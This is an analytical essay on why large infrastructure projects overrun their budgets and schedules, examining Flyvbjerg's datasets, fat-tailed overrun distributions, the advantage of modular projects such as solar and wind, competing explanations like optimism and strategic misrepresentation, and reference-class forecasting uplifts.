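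The owners of two half-built reactors at the V.C. Summer site in South Carolina suspended work in 2017 after spending billions of dollars. A sample of completed reactors would omit these two. Locatelli recommends comparing nuclear plants by construction time rather than cost, because construction time doesn't need to be adjusted for inflation, exchange rates or financing. He also doubts that past plants are a useful guide to radically different designs.

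### Benefits that fall short

A project can finish on budget and still attract fewer users than forecast. In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021), Flyvbjerg and Bester compared forecasts with outcomes for 2,062 public investments of eight types, from 1927 to 2013. They measured benefits, such as passengers carried, mostly in the first year of operation. On average, benefits were 34% lower than forecast for railways and 58% lower for bus rapid transit (buses on their own lanes, with stations). Benefit forecasts for roads, bridges, buildings and power plants were about right on average.

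Cost overruns and benefit shortfalls compound. On average, railways in this sample cost 1.40 times the estimate and delivered 0.66 times the estimated benefits. If both averages applied to a line that promised £1.40 of benefits per pound spent, it would deliver about 66 pence per pound. First-year figures probably understate railways' benefits, because passengers may take several years to change their habits, but the shortfall is large.

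In 80% of cases, higher benefits did not make up for the cost overrun. The evidence for this is thinner than the sample size suggests, since only 327 of the 2,062 investments had data on both costs and benefits. Flyvbjerg and Bester attribute to the economist Albert Hirschman the more hopeful view that planners underestimate benefits as well as costs, so that projects come out well in the end. This happened with Denmark's Great Belt bridge, which cost 45% more than planned but had benefits 90% higher than forecast.

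### Do most projects run over?

The most quoted figure on megaprojects is that 91.5% of projects go over budget, over schedule or both. It comes from *How Big Things Get Done*, a 2023 book by Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner, as reported in strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* In the 2026 dataset of Flyvbjerg and colleagues, only 51% of projects cost more than estimated, though both figures come from the same group's database.

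The two figures are compatible because a project that is late but within budget counts toward the 91.5% and not toward the 51%. If both describe the same projects, 51% went over budget, about 41% were late but within budget, and 8.5% met both targets. About 83% of the projects that stayed within budget would then have been late. That is plausible, given that eight in ten dams were late and that public IT projects typically stayed within budget while taking 24% longer on average. But the underlying projects must differ somewhat, because the mean cost overrun is 62% in the book and about 52% when calculated from the 2026 figures.

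The 51% also mostly reflects IT and road projects, which make up 68% of the dataset. Many of the IT projects are tiny, and it is uncertain how much they lower the figure. According to the 2022 study, overruns and underruns in IT were about equally frequent, but its count of projects that more than doubled their budgets implies that roughly 40% went over, with many landing exactly on the estimate. If the true share for IT is between 40% and 50%, then between 52% and 61% of the other projects went over. The share is certainly higher for some types. At least 55% of the nuclear plants and 76% of the Olympics went over budget, since that many exceeded their budgets by more than 50%.

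If planners honestly gave the figure they thought they had an even chance of meeting, we would expect about half of projects to overrun, and 51% did. So the 2026 data don't support the claim that errors fall mainly on one side if we count projects, but they do if we add up the errors, because the overruns are larger than the underruns, as they were in the Netherlands.

The 91.5% supports a different conclusion, that projects seldom meet both their budget and their planned opening date. It doesn't show that nine in ten went over budget, and it doesn't measure how late they were, since a project that opens a week late counts the same as one that opens a decade late. strategy+business also cites the book's finding that fewer than 1% of projects meet their budget and schedule and deliver the promised benefits. If so, fewer than one in eight of the projects that were on budget and on time also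 delivered their benefits, which is hard to reconcile with the fairly accurate benefit forecasts for roads and power plants. Few projects have data on all three measures, so the 1% figure deserves less weight than the other two.

Measured schedule delays average 44% for large dams, with a median of 27%, and 24% for public IT projects. With delays of that size, a project planned to take four years would take about five to just under six years.

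## Extreme overruns and the exception of modular projects

A few disasters can account for most of a project type's average overrun, as they do in IT. Among IT projects that go at least 50% over budget, the average overrun is 447%, according to *Rethinking Digitalization and Climate* (2024). To judge how badly a project could go wrong, an owner needs to know how quickly overruns become rarer as they get larger.

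### The Pareto distribution

Researchers often describe the upper tail of such data with a Pareto distribution. Of the cases above a starting value m, the share that also exceed a larger value x is (m/x)^α. A lower exponent α means a fatter tail. If α is 1, half of the projects that reach twice their estimates also reach four times their estimates, half of those reach eight times, and so on.

For α above 1, the mean of the tail is αm/(α − 1), which grows without limit as α falls toward 1. The mean is infinite when α is 1 or below, and the variance is infinite when α is 2 or below. Any actual set of projects has a finite average, but if the underlying mean is infinite, that average never converges as the set grows, because eventually a new project is large enough to shift it. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) lists other quantities with an α near or below 1, including city sizes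 and deaths in major earthquakes.

In their 2026 paper, Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted a Pareto distribution to the overruns of each of two groups of projects. The first group, which they call "modular natives", consists of 612 solar, wind, electricity transmission and pipeline projects, all designed from the outset as repetitions of a standard unit. The exponent, α, is 2.63 for this group and 0.97 for the other 10,399 projects. The table shows what these exponents would imply for projects already 50% over budget, a ratio of 1.5.

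| Projects with a ratio above 1.5 | α = 2.63 | α = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| Share that reach 3 | 16% | 51% |
| Share that reach 15 | 0.2% | 11% |
| Mean ratio, if the highest possible is 15 | 2.40 | 5.1 |
| Mean ratio, if the highest possible is 150 | 2.42 | 8.9 |
| Mean ratio, if the highest possible is 1,500 | 2.42 | 13.0 |

Real overruns have a ceiling, since owners eventually cancel the project or run out of money. The ceiling hardly affects the mean when α is 2.63, but when α is 0.97 the mean depends largely on where the ceiling is, which nobody knows in advance.

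### Where the fitted tail begins

The table assumes that both tails follow a Pareto distribution from 1.5 upward. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe the upper tail only as the 5,596 projects with a ratio above 1, which suggests that the fit starts at 1.0, but that can't be right for the larger group. Between 48% and 54% of its projects overran, depending on how the 5,596 divide between the two groups. If an α of 0.97 applied from 1.0 upward, 67% of the projects that overran would be more than 50% over budget. That is about a third of the whole group, but the paper reports 19%. To match that figure, a tail starting at 1.0 would need an α of roughly 2.5, close to the modular projects' exponent.

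The 0.97 must therefore describe a part of the tail that starts farther out. The 2022 study of IT projects by Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted the exponent from many starting points, which gives some idea of how far. (It reports the exponent of the probability density, α plus one, so the figures here are one lower.) α was 2.2 when the fit started at a ratio of 1.0, and 1.3 when it started at 2.0, where the fit was best. It fell below 1 only for starting points between about 7 and 19. The fit from 2.0 implies that roughly 100 of the 4,677 projects, or about 2%, cost more than seven times their estimates.

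If the 2026 fit starts at a similar point, the infinite mean applies only to a few catastrophic overruns, not to every project that is 50% over. Combining the 2022 fit with the 2026 share of large IT overruns implies that about a third of IT projects that are 50% over would reach three times their estimate, rather than the half shown in the table.

It is also uncertain whether α is below 1. The standard error of an estimated α is about α divided by the square root of the number of projects in the tail. Even if the tail included all of the roughly 1,940 projects in the larger group that were more than 50% over, the 95% interval would run from 0.93 to 1.01. The mean can also be infinite only under certain distributions, and a lognormal, though skewed, always has a finite mean. The 2022 study rejected the lognormal for IT overruns (p = 0.02 and 0.03 on two tests) but not the Pareto.

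Schedule overruns seem to have a thinner tail than cost overruns. Among the 962 IT projects with schedule data, the fitted α was 2.3 for those that took at least 1.08 times as long as planned, so the mean and variance are finite. On this fit, about a quarter of projects that run more than 8% late take more than twice as long as planned.

### Why repetition reduces overruns

Flyvbjerg and colleagues use the definition of a module from Baldwin and Clark's *Design Rules* (2000), which is a unit whose parts depend strongly on one another but only weakly on parts of other modules. A problem in one module therefore tends not to spread to others. By contrast, in an IT system with many dependencies, one late or faulty component can force changes in dozens of others.

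The 2022 study simulated this with a system of 300 components, each costing one unit. About half had no links to others, while one had links to 75. In each of 5,000 runs, one randomly chosen component overran by up to 280 units, and every component down the chain then overran by the same amount. One component's overrun could not double the system's cost on its own, but the cascades produced a Pareto tail with an α of 1.5. However, the simulated tail began at 28.7 times the estimate, compared with 2.0 in the real data, and nothing is known about how much of an overrun passes from one component to the next in real projects. The simulation makes dependencies a plausible cause of extreme overruns but doesn't establish that they are the actual cause.

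When units depend little on one another, errors in their costs can also average out. If 100 identical units each have a cost that is uncertain by 30%, and the errors are independent, the total is uncertain by only 3%. A rise in the price of steel would not average out, because it would affect all the units.

Repetition also gives builders a chance to learn. Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles* quotes Flyvbjerg as saying that people are "very bad at getting things right the first time". Flyvbjerg's *Four Ways to Scale Up* (2021) traces the idea to a program he helped plan in Nepal, which built 20,000 schools and classrooms from three basic designs. Builders covered the first 19 districts in about a year, used that experience in the next ones, and finished years ahead of schedule.

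Solar power is the clearest case. A solar farm consists of arrays of panels, which consist of cells, so each level repeats the one below. The price of panels has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of production. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say this led to a 90% drop over the past decade, with production doubling about every three years, but these figures are inconsistent. Production would have doubled only about three times in the decade, which would cut the price by about half. A 90% drop takes about ten doublings, so either production grew much faster or something other than learning contributed. Estimates improve because planners know what thousands of identical panels have cost, which gives them a ready-made outside view. Falling prices alone don't reduce overruns, because planners can lower their estimates to match.

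Projects made of repeated units can also be quick, which leaves less time for something to go wrong. The London Array, a $3 billion offshore wind farm, had all 175 turbines working 25 months after construction began in 2011. An extension to the Walney wind farm, finished by 2018, took less than a year to build. Its 87 larger turbines have slightly more total capacity than the London Array.

A modular project can be useful before it is finished. Tesla started work on its battery factory in Nevada in late 2014 and was making products in the first section by the third quarter of 2015. At the official opening in 2016, only three of the 21 planned blocks were complete. The factory was still under construction when Flyvbjerg wrote in 2021, so it is better evidence of early output than of on-time completion. By contrast, a reactor that is 95% complete produces no electricity. Japan spent $12 billion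 on Monju, a prototype reactor that reportedly generated power for one hour before the government decided in 2016 to close it.

### Chinese manufacturing

China now makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels and more than 60% of its wind turbines. Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute this to "superscaling", which means expanding production of standard units so fast that costs fall quickly. They argue that China's ability to do this is itself a major innovation. These manufacturers also had subsidies, a large skilled workforce and government support, and the paper doesn't separate these from the effect of modularity. Only 141 of its 11,011 projects are Chinese, so its overrun figures provide little evidence about whether China builds more predictably than other countries.

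By contrast, the cost of nuclear plants has generally risen with experience, according to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, even in China, which is building more of them than any other country. Building many of something is evidently not enough to lower costs if each one is still largely custom-built.

A manufacturer can also produce quickly, meet its budget and schedule, and still overestimate demand. Project Syndicate's *Overcapacity is China's biggest AI advantage* describes China's expansion as aggressive to the point of overproduction. It reports that Chinese factories install around 280,000 industrial robots a year, roughly half the world total.

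### Does the difference come from modularity?

The comparison in the 2026 paper is weaker than its statistics suggest. There is no generally accepted measure of modularity, so Flyvbjerg and colleagues ranked the 23 project types by mean overrun and then classified the four with the lowest overruns as modular. If they had named those four before seeing the ranking, the match would have been impressive, since there are 8,855 ways to choose four types out of 23. Choosing them afterwards guaranteed that the modular group would have the lower mean, whether or not modularity was the reason.

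Pipelines make up 437 of the 612 modular projects, and 42 of the 51 that went more than 50% over budget. The exponent of 2.63 therefore mostly describes pipelines, whose record is almost identical to that of roads, the best-performing type in the other group. The estimate is also imprecise. If the tail starts at 1.5, the exponent's 95% interval runs from about 1.9 to 3.4, so the variance may not be finite.

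IT has a similar influence on the other group, where it accounts for 5,360 of the 10,399 projects. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025), an earlier study from Flyvbjerg's group, fitted each of the 23 types separately and found an exponent (α) of 1 or less only for IT. When a sample mixes several distributions, the one with the fattest tail dominates the extremes, so IT alone could pull the whole group's exponent below 1. The infinite mean is therefore a finding about IT and not about dams or nuclear plants, though their variance could still be infinite if their exponents lie between 1 and 2.

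Separating out pipelines and IT gives a fairer comparison. The figures below are weighted averages of the published results for each type.

| Group | Projects | Mean actual cost divided by estimate | Share more than 50% over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, wind and transmission | 175 | 1.08 | 5% |
| Pipelines | 437 | 1.14 | 10% |
| All other types except IT | 5,039 | 1.33 | 19% |
| IT | 5,360 | 1.73 | 18% |

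Solar, wind and transmission projects still do much better than the rest, even though the contrast between finite and infinite means no longer holds. Other researchers find the same ordering. Laura Hurley of Boston University describes a study there of 662 energy projects in 83 countries, which on average cost 40% more than expected. Solar and transmission had the best records, and wind also did well, while nuclear plants had an average cost overrun of 102.5%. Some of the projects may also be in Flyvbjerg's database, but the Boston group compared them by technology and didn't have to decide which were modular.

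The pattern for project size also fits the theory. Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects* reports that, in an older study by Sovacool and colleagues, larger wind, solar and transmission projects had fewer overruns, while larger dams had more. *Cost Performance and Risk in the Construction of Offshore and Onshore Wind* found no significant relationship between a wind farm's size and its overrun. We would expect either result if adding turbines makes a project bigger without making it much more complicated.

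But these projects have advantages besides repetition. Solar farms and onshore wind farms need little tunneling or deep excavation, and their owners may commit only after suppliers have fixed most of the prices, which would make the baseline more accurate. The site evidently also matters. In the same wind study, most onshore farms came in under budget, while results for offshore farms varied more, although both consist of repeated turbines.

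### Placing a new kind of project

Projects of the same type can differ in how modular they are. The 2026 paper puts rail, tunnels and buildings in the non-modular group, but Flyvbjerg's list of the best modular projects, in Informed Infrastructure's *Research from Saïd Business School shows how to slash the cost*, includes Madrid's metro and the Empire State Building. According to Saïd Business School, he advises planners of bespoke projects to use tested technology in repeatable ways, as Madrid did. The advice is sensible, but it makes it easy to call a project modular because it went well. A fair test has to use features that an outsider could check before construction starts.

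The most useful feature to check is probably whether builders have already made the same unit many times. The 20% learning rate was first observed in aircraft production in the 1930s, yet aerospace projects in the 2026 dataset overran by 60% on average, perhaps because many of them involved developing something new. A second feature is whether one unit can fail or arrive late without holding up the others, and whether the finished units are useful in the meantime. If all the units depend on one substation or cooling plant, that shared part limits how modular the project is. A third is how much of the budget goes on the units and how much on foundations, permits and other site-specific work. A project could easily have the first feature but not the others, in which case it would be safer to estimate the repeated and bespoke parts separately. Flyvbjerg and colleagues already list data centers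 among the modular natives, but as a type they still need data on.

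## Why plans fall short: optimism, deception, selection or changed plans

When a railway costs twice its estimate, the planners may have been too optimistic, or they may have known the estimate was too low and not said so. The government may have chosen the railway from a long list of projects because its estimate happened to be too low. Or the engineers may have built something different from what the estimate described. Any of these can produce the same overrun, and several can affect one project, but they have different implications for an outsider reading the plan.

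### Optimism

Optimism bias is an unintended, systematic tendency to underestimate costs and schedules and overestimate benefits. Psychologists usually attribute it to planners' reliance on the inside view. The best evidence comes from *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994), which reports five studies with university students. In four of them, the students predicted when they would finish a task of their own.

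| Task | Average days predicted | Average days taken | Finished by predicted date | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honors thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% | not asked |
| School assignment | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37% | 74% |
| Personal task, such as fixing a bicycle | 5.0 | 9.2 | 43% | 70% |
| School project, thinking aloud | 6.0 | 7.1 | 44% | 84% |
| One-hour computer tutorial, no prompting | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | not asked |

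In the first four rows, the averages leave out tasks that were still unfinished when the researchers stopped checking, so they probably understate the error. The thesis writers also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. That date was 49 days away on average, and fewer than half of them finished by then. Their predictions were still informative, since students who predicted later dates tended to finish later (a correlation of 0.77).

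A wish to look good may explain some of the students' optimism. In their second study, Buehler and colleagues told half of the students that the researchers would compare their predictions with their results, which should have given them a reason to be realistic. Their predictions were just as optimistic as those of the other students. In another experiment, however, people who made their predictions anonymously showed no optimistic bias.

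In the third study, students spoke their thoughts aloud while they made a prediction. On average, 71% of these thoughts were plans for getting the task done, 3% were about possible obstacles and 1% were about past problems. When the researchers asked, most of the students could remember being late with a similar project. But they blamed their own lateness on causes that were more temporary and more specific to that project than the causes they gave for a friend's lateness, so they had less reason to expect another delay.

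Remembering the past did not help much by itself. Before predicting when they would finish the computer tutorial, some students recalled that they typically finished assignments about a day before the deadline, but they were still about as optimistic as students who were not asked about the past. The bias disappeared only in a group that also had to describe how the tutorial could end up taking them as long as usual. Individual predictions in that group were still off by about two days, but predictions that were too late now balanced those that were too early.

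In the fifth study, other students predicted how long the unprompted group would take to finish the tutorial. The group had predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8. The other students had seen the group's predictions but were still too pessimistic, expecting 8.5 days.

Later researchers have found the same underestimation many times, and *Backward planning* lists studies of it in personal, academic and work-related tasks. Attempts to correct it have had less consistent results. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, could not reproduce an earlier finding that students became realistic after listing reasons they might do poorly in an exam. Some research on students has found no bias when they predict hours of work instead of a finishing date, which suggests that people mostly overlook interruptions and competing demands.

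The experiments are good evidence that honest people underestimate how long their own tasks will take, but they can't show how much of the 96% average overrun on large dams comes from this bias. The students predicted time, not money, and had little to lose if they were wrong by a few days. Many people also contribute to the estimate for a dam, including outsiders who should be less prone to the bias.

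### Deception

Strategic misrepresentation is the deliberate understatement of cost or time to win approval or funding. Flyvbjerg and colleagues explain it with principal-agent theory, the branch of economics about people who must rely on others with different interests. A city that wants a tunnel competes with other cities for state money, and it knows more about the tunnel's likely cost than the state does. A low estimate improves its chances, and the next election usually comes before the full cost must be paid. The consultants who prepare the estimate want the city to hire them again, so they also have a reason to keep it low.

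The best evidence of deception is that planners have admitted it. In the 1980s the American transport scholar Martin Wachs interviewed forecasters, who told him in case after case that they had revised their figures repeatedly because their superiors were not satisfied. Flyvbjerg and colleagues retell one of his examples, in which a local politician who wanted a federal grant had a planner raise the passenger forecast and lower the cost forecast. When the finished project attracted fewer passengers and cost more than forecast, the politician told the press that the staff had made a big mistake. Flyvbjerg and two co-authors heard similar accounts in interviews more than a decade later. One planner told them that planners often know the budget is too low but find it hard to tell the politicians. These interviews are not fully independent confirmation, because Wachs had supervised Flyvbjerg's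 doctoral work, as Flyvbjerg discloses.

The Sydney Opera House is the most famous case. Its published budget of 7 million Australian dollars was meant to win approval before an election, and the building cost 102 million. By one later premier's account, Joe Cahill, the premier at the time, told his people to make so much progress on the site that no successor could stop the work. Kim Utzon, the architect's son, says that the published budget was an eighth of the real one, that the real overrun was only about 100%, and that "the rest was politics". He has a family reputation to defend, but if he is right, even this building had a large unplanned overrun.

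Interviews and anecdotes show that deception happens, but not how often. Both the planner and the politician in Wachs's example had a motive to blame the other. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) instead used statistics to examine whether underestimated costs were "error or lie", a phrase from their title. If the errors were honest, they argued, overestimates should be about as common as underestimates, but 86% of their transport projects overran, far more than chance would explain. They also argued that better techniques should have reduced technical errors and experience should have reduced optimism, yet overruns had not shrunk in 70 years. They concluded that political and economic motives explained the pattern best.

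Both halves of this argument have a gap. The experiments on students give little reason to think that experience cures optimism, and honest errors need not balance out among the projects that get built, as the selection model below shows. Flyvbjerg has since softened his position. By 2009 he and his co-authors described delusion and deception as complementary, and in 2018 they named psychological and political bias together as the root cause.

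Estimated costs can also rise steeply where the estimators have little to gain from setting them low. In *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, Eliasson (2024) found that the estimated costs of Swedish road and rail projects rose by almost 60% on average between their first appearance in the national investment plan and the point when they were ready for construction. The Swedish Transport Administration plans and builds all of them, and its budget depends on the total national grant, so Eliasson sees no reason for it to understate the cost of any one project. He lists the agency as an affiliation, so his view should be treated with some caution. He also accepts that outside promoters have an incentive to supply flattering figures, and that the government sometimes orders the agency to include a project before it has been properly assessed.

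### Selection

An owner who chooses projects by their estimated costs will tend to choose those whose estimates are too low. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, proved that this selection alone is enough to cause overruns. In their model, each candidate project has a true payoff and a forecast payoff, and the forecast errors average zero across all candidates. The owner builds a project if its forecast, together with some unrelated considerations, clears a threshold. The average forecast for the projects that get built is then always too high, because overestimating a project's payoff makes it more likely to clear the threshold. Projects rejected because their payoffs were underestimated are never built, so those errors go undiscovered.

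Suppose ten projects would each cost 100 million, and each has an honest estimate with a standard error of 20%. If the errors are normally distributed, the lowest of the ten estimates will on average be 1.54 standard errors below the true cost. That puts it at about 69 million, or 31% too low. An owner who picks that project will budget 69 million and pay 100 million, an overrun of about 45%, even though no planner was biased. With only two candidates, the lower estimate would be about 11% too low and the overrun about 13%.

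Real projects differ in their true costs and benefits, so a project that looks good often is good, and selection has a weaker effect. To measure this, Eliasson and Fosgerau took 461 road and rail projects that had competed for a place in Sweden's investment plan for 2010 to 2021. They treated the official costs and benefits as the truth, added random errors, and picked the 100 projects with the best apparent ratio of benefits to costs. Errors with a standard deviation of 30% produced an average cost overrun of about 15%, and a standard deviation of 50% produced an overrun of about 30%. Forecast benefits were too high by similar amounts. Average overruns in 21 published studies range from 0% to 50%, so selection could account for many of them.

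In the model, a government that reacts to overruns by demanding a higher forecast payoff will get better projects on average, but they will fall further short of their forecasts, because a higher threshold c makes the bias larger.

Selection can explain overruns only if projects compete on the basis of their estimates, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Eliasson and Fosgerau cite some studies in which the ratio of benefits to costs influenced governments' choices and others in which it had little or no effect. They argue that cost, at least, nearly always matters because money is scarce, and that many ideas are dropped before anyone publishes an estimate. This is plausible but hard to check. They also say they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion, since promoters may be lying as well.

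The distribution of overruns is also hard to explain by selection alone. In the example with ten equal candidates, the chosen project overruns unless all ten estimates are too high, which happens about once in a thousand times. So with strong selection and ordinary errors, almost every project should overrun by a moderate amount. But the median IT project cost what its owner expected, and the mean overrun on dams is more than three times the median. Selection may explain much of the typical overrun on a road or railway, though it doesn't explain the largest overruns unless a few errors are far larger than the rest.

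The timing of cost growth fits the model better. Politicians rarely cancel a Swedish project once it is in the national plan, so they in effect choose projects based on the earliest and roughest estimates. Most of the cost growth comes soon after that choice. Eliasson found that 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022 cost on average only 4% more than estimated at the final go-ahead, and the median difference was 1%. The model predicts almost no bias at that stage because hardly any projects drop out then. However, optimism that fades as engineers learn more about a site would produce the same pattern.

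### Changed plans

Planners make early estimates before a project is fully designed. Engineers may not have drilled into the ground yet, and a tunnel needs more support if the rock is worse than expected. A regulator may tighten a safety rule when a reactor is half built, forcing the owner to redesign parts that already exist. Owners also add stations, noise barriers and better finishes. Costs can rise in all these ways even if nobody misjudged the cost of the original design.

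Data on industrial megaprojects from Edward Merrow, the founder of a project-analysis consultancy, support this explanation. Locatelli summarizes Merrow's finding that projects with thorough early engineering and planning usually keep to their budgets, while those whose owners commit to little more than a concept can be expected to miss theirs by 50% or more. Merrow advises companies on this kind of preparation, so he has a commercial interest in the finding. Owners who skip it may also be careless or rushed in other ways, so better preparation may not account for the whole difference.

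Eliasson gives several reasons why changes to a project raise its costs more often than they lower them. People who want an addition can see what they would gain, but nobody argues for whatever other project the money could have paid for. Managers whose main task is to get the project built tend to treat the estimate as a sum they may spend, and have little reason to look for a cheaper design. Landowners and municipalities whose consent is needed can demand extras because everyone knows the government won't cancel.

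Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that scope changes, geology and bad weather raise costs, but deny that they are root causes, because planners have met all of these before and could allow for them. They think the underlying cause is the planners' bias, and that people blame the changes because they are easier to see. The experiments on students offer some support, because people who explain their own delays by temporary, one-off causes will tend to report changed plans whatever really happened. This is also a reason to give less weight to the Gulf consultants who told Walsh and Walker that changes accounted for their projects' cost growth.

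The reply is convincing for rain and bad soil, but less so for a rule that no one had proposed when the estimate was made, or a station the owner added because the city had grown. If every omission counts as bias, no overrun could be evidence against the theory. A fairer test is whether a planner with access to the record of similar projects would have included an allowance. For most scope growth, such a planner would have, because it happens so regularly, even if no one could have named the particular change.

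### Hirschman's hiding hand

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1967 that underestimating a project's difficulties can be useful. He thought people also underestimate their own ability to solve problems, so they would never start good projects if they knew the difficulties in advance. When what he called a "hiding hand" conceals the difficulties, people commit themselves, run into trouble, and then find solutions they could not have imagined beforehand.

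Hirschman's claim holds only if people underestimate benefits by at least as much as costs. Flyvbjerg and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein tested this in 2016 on a far larger sample than Hirschman's 11 projects. They found that it was rare, and that a "malevolent" hiding hand, in which people underestimate costs and overestimate benefits, was common. Flyvbjerg and Bester likewise found that benefits failed to make up for the cost overrun in 80% of cases.

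Hirschman still has defenders. Walsh and Walker cite Lepenies, who considers Hirschman's observations sound in principle, and Ika, who found signs of problem-solving and luck in 161 projects funded by the World Bank. Ika's study appears to be the one Flyvbjerg's group criticized for relying on ratings that supervisors gave from memory.

Comparing results with the forecast also doesn't quite settle the matter. If a project was forecast to produce £2.00 of benefits per pound spent and produced £1.20, it would count against Hirschman, yet it was worth building, and an honest forecast might have deterred its backers. The test does refute the idea that projects generally turn out better than planned. A false estimate helps bad projects start as easily as good ones, so an owner can't use Hirschman's argument to defend a particular low figure.

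### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Benefits | Trend over time | Private projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | Lower than forecast | Better only if planners learn from past errors | Overrun too |
| Deception | Lower than forecast where a high forecast helps to win approval | No better while the incentives last | Smaller overruns where owners risk their own money |
| Selection | Lower than forecast if the forecasts influence the choice | Better if estimates become more precise | Overrun too |
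| Changed plans | As forecast, or higher if the owner adds features | Better if owners design more before they commit | Overrun too, unless the owner freezes the design |

Data on benefits are the best way to tell the explanations apart. Flyvbjerg and Bester found that the benefits of railways were 34% below forecast, which changed plans alone cannot explain. For roads, the forecasts were about right on average, which is hard to reconcile with optimism about everything. Yet according to Flyvbjerg, there is an even chance that demand for a road will differ from the forecast by more than 20%. If governments had used such noisy forecasts to decide which roads to build, then under the selection model the forecasts would have been too high on average. They were not, so governments probably chose roads on other grounds, or mainly on cost. The contrast with railways fits deception if rail promoters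 have to compete harder for grants, but it would also fit selection if the choice of railways depended more on the forecasts.

The trend over time is weaker evidence about the cause of overruns than Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl supposed. Overruns in transport, dams and IT have stayed about the same size, which is evidence against the idea that better calculation alone would fix them. But this could result from deception, from optimism that people don't learn from, or from selection among estimates that are as rough as they used to be. Planners of large projects also get little practice, since a decade or more may pass before they see how an estimate turned out.

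Private companies' projects overrun too, which suggests that politics is not the only cause. Eurotunnel, the private company behind the Channel Tunnel, told investors that 10% was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. Construction went 80% over budget, and revenues were half the forecast. But Eurotunnel was selling shares and so had a motive to sound optimistic, which makes it a poor test of whether honest optimism causes overruns. Private IT projects had smaller average overruns than public ones (1.4 times the estimate, compared with 2.1), as we would expect if deception contributed to overruns, though the two groups may differ in many other ways.

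A better test comes from a study by the Rand Corporation, a research institute, of 44 chemical process plants owned by companies such as 3M, du Pont and Texaco. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that the plants cost more than twice their initial estimates, and that a year after start-up about half of them produced less than 75% of their design capacity. The managers also underestimated the remaining cost at every later stage. Selection can't easily explain these later underestimates, because a new estimate made after a project is chosen should be right on average. Optimism or anchoring on the first estimate can explain them. Managers competing for their company's money may also have deliberately underestimated costs. The plants used new technology, so the findings apply more to first attempts than to routine construction.

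### Overruns as evidence of optimism

A single overrun is weak evidence of optimism, because all four explanations predict it. Even an unbiased planner's projects can overrun on average if the planner reports the most likely cost. Suppose a bridge has a 70% chance of costing 100 million, a 20% chance of costing 130 million and a 10% chance of costing 250 million. A planner who always reports the most likely cost, 100 million, will be exactly right on 70% of such bridges, but their average cost will be 121 million, an overrun of 21%. Something like this may be happening in Sweden, where Eliasson found that the most common change in an early estimate was close to zero, although the average change was almost 60%.

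A high average overrun across many projects is better evidence, but how much better depends on the size of the overrun and on how the owners chose projects. Selection alone could produce the 28% average overrun of the transport projects in the 2002 study if early estimates were off by around 50%. Selection is a much less likely explanation for nuclear plants, which cost 2.2 times their estimates on average. An owner choosing between just two plants with the same true cost would see an average overrun that large only if the estimates had a standard error of almost 100%, which would make them nearly useless.

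To isolate the effect of optimism, researchers would need forecasts made by people with no stake in approval, before anyone had selected the projects, and for a product that did not change. The student experiments come close to meeting these conditions, but almost no construction data do. Eliasson concludes that we don't know whether optimism is an important cause of overruns. That is a fair conclusion about the size of the effect, but the evidence from the experiments and the process plants makes it unlikely that optimism has no effect.

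A forecaster with nothing to sell has no motive to deceive, but can repeat someone else's deception by copying an announced cost or opening date. Copying published figures also brings in selection bias, because announced projects have already won a competition that favors low estimates, and adding up their figures adds up their errors. Making a fresh estimate of each project removes this part of the bias.

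Optimism about one's own work should also matter less, since the outsiders in the fifth student study predicted finishing dates that were too late. Anchoring is a greater danger. In an experiment that Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe, experienced estate agents visited a house and received booklets about it that differed only in the listing price, which the researchers had raised or lowered by up to 11%. The agents' valuations rose and fell with the listing price, but the agents insisted that it had made no difference. A forecaster who starts from the opening date a company gives and adds a few months may be making the same mistake.

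Changed plans are as much a problem for an outside forecaster as for the planner. The outsider knows even less about the soil, the permits and the extras that the neighbors will demand, and has to allow for them without knowing which will occur. Outside forecasters also tend to report the most likely outcome. If a forecaster adds up the most likely duration of each step in a long chain, and each step can run very late but only slightly early, the total will be too short on average, even if the forecaster is neutral.

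## Correcting a plan with the record of similar projects

A planner can correct an estimate without knowing why earlier ones were too low. In reference-class forecasting, the planner measures how far similar finished projects missed their estimates and adds a matching allowance to the new estimate. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi developed the first official version for the UK's Department for Transport, which published it in 2004. The method makes a budget more realistic but, as Locatelli points out, doesn't reduce the project's cost.

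### From past overruns to an uplift

1. Choose a reference class of finished projects that resemble the planned one. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, put the usual minimum at 20 to 30 projects.
2. Collect the estimate and the outcome for each project, in constant prices and from the same stage of planning.
3. Sort the overruns from smallest to largest, which gives the share of projects that stayed within any given overrun.
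4. Decide what chance of exceeding the budget is acceptable, and read off the uplift. For a 20% chance, the uplift is the overrun that 80% of the projects did not exceed.
5. Raise or lower the uplift only on objective evidence that the project is riskier or safer than the class.

Suppose a city estimates that a metro line will cost £300 million before contingency. The British uplifts for rail, which the city could add to that estimate, are based on 46 finished projects, and those for roads on 172.

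| Chance of staying within budget | Road uplift | Rail uplift | Budget for the metro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 40% | £420 million |
| 80% | 32% | 57% | £471 million |
| 90% | 45% | 68% | £504 million |

To raise its chance of staying within budget from 50% to 80%, the city must budget another £51 million. (Flyvbjerg's version of this example gives £504 million for 80% certainty, but that is the figure for 90%.) The uplift replaces the planners' contingency, so adding it to that contingency would count the same risks twice.

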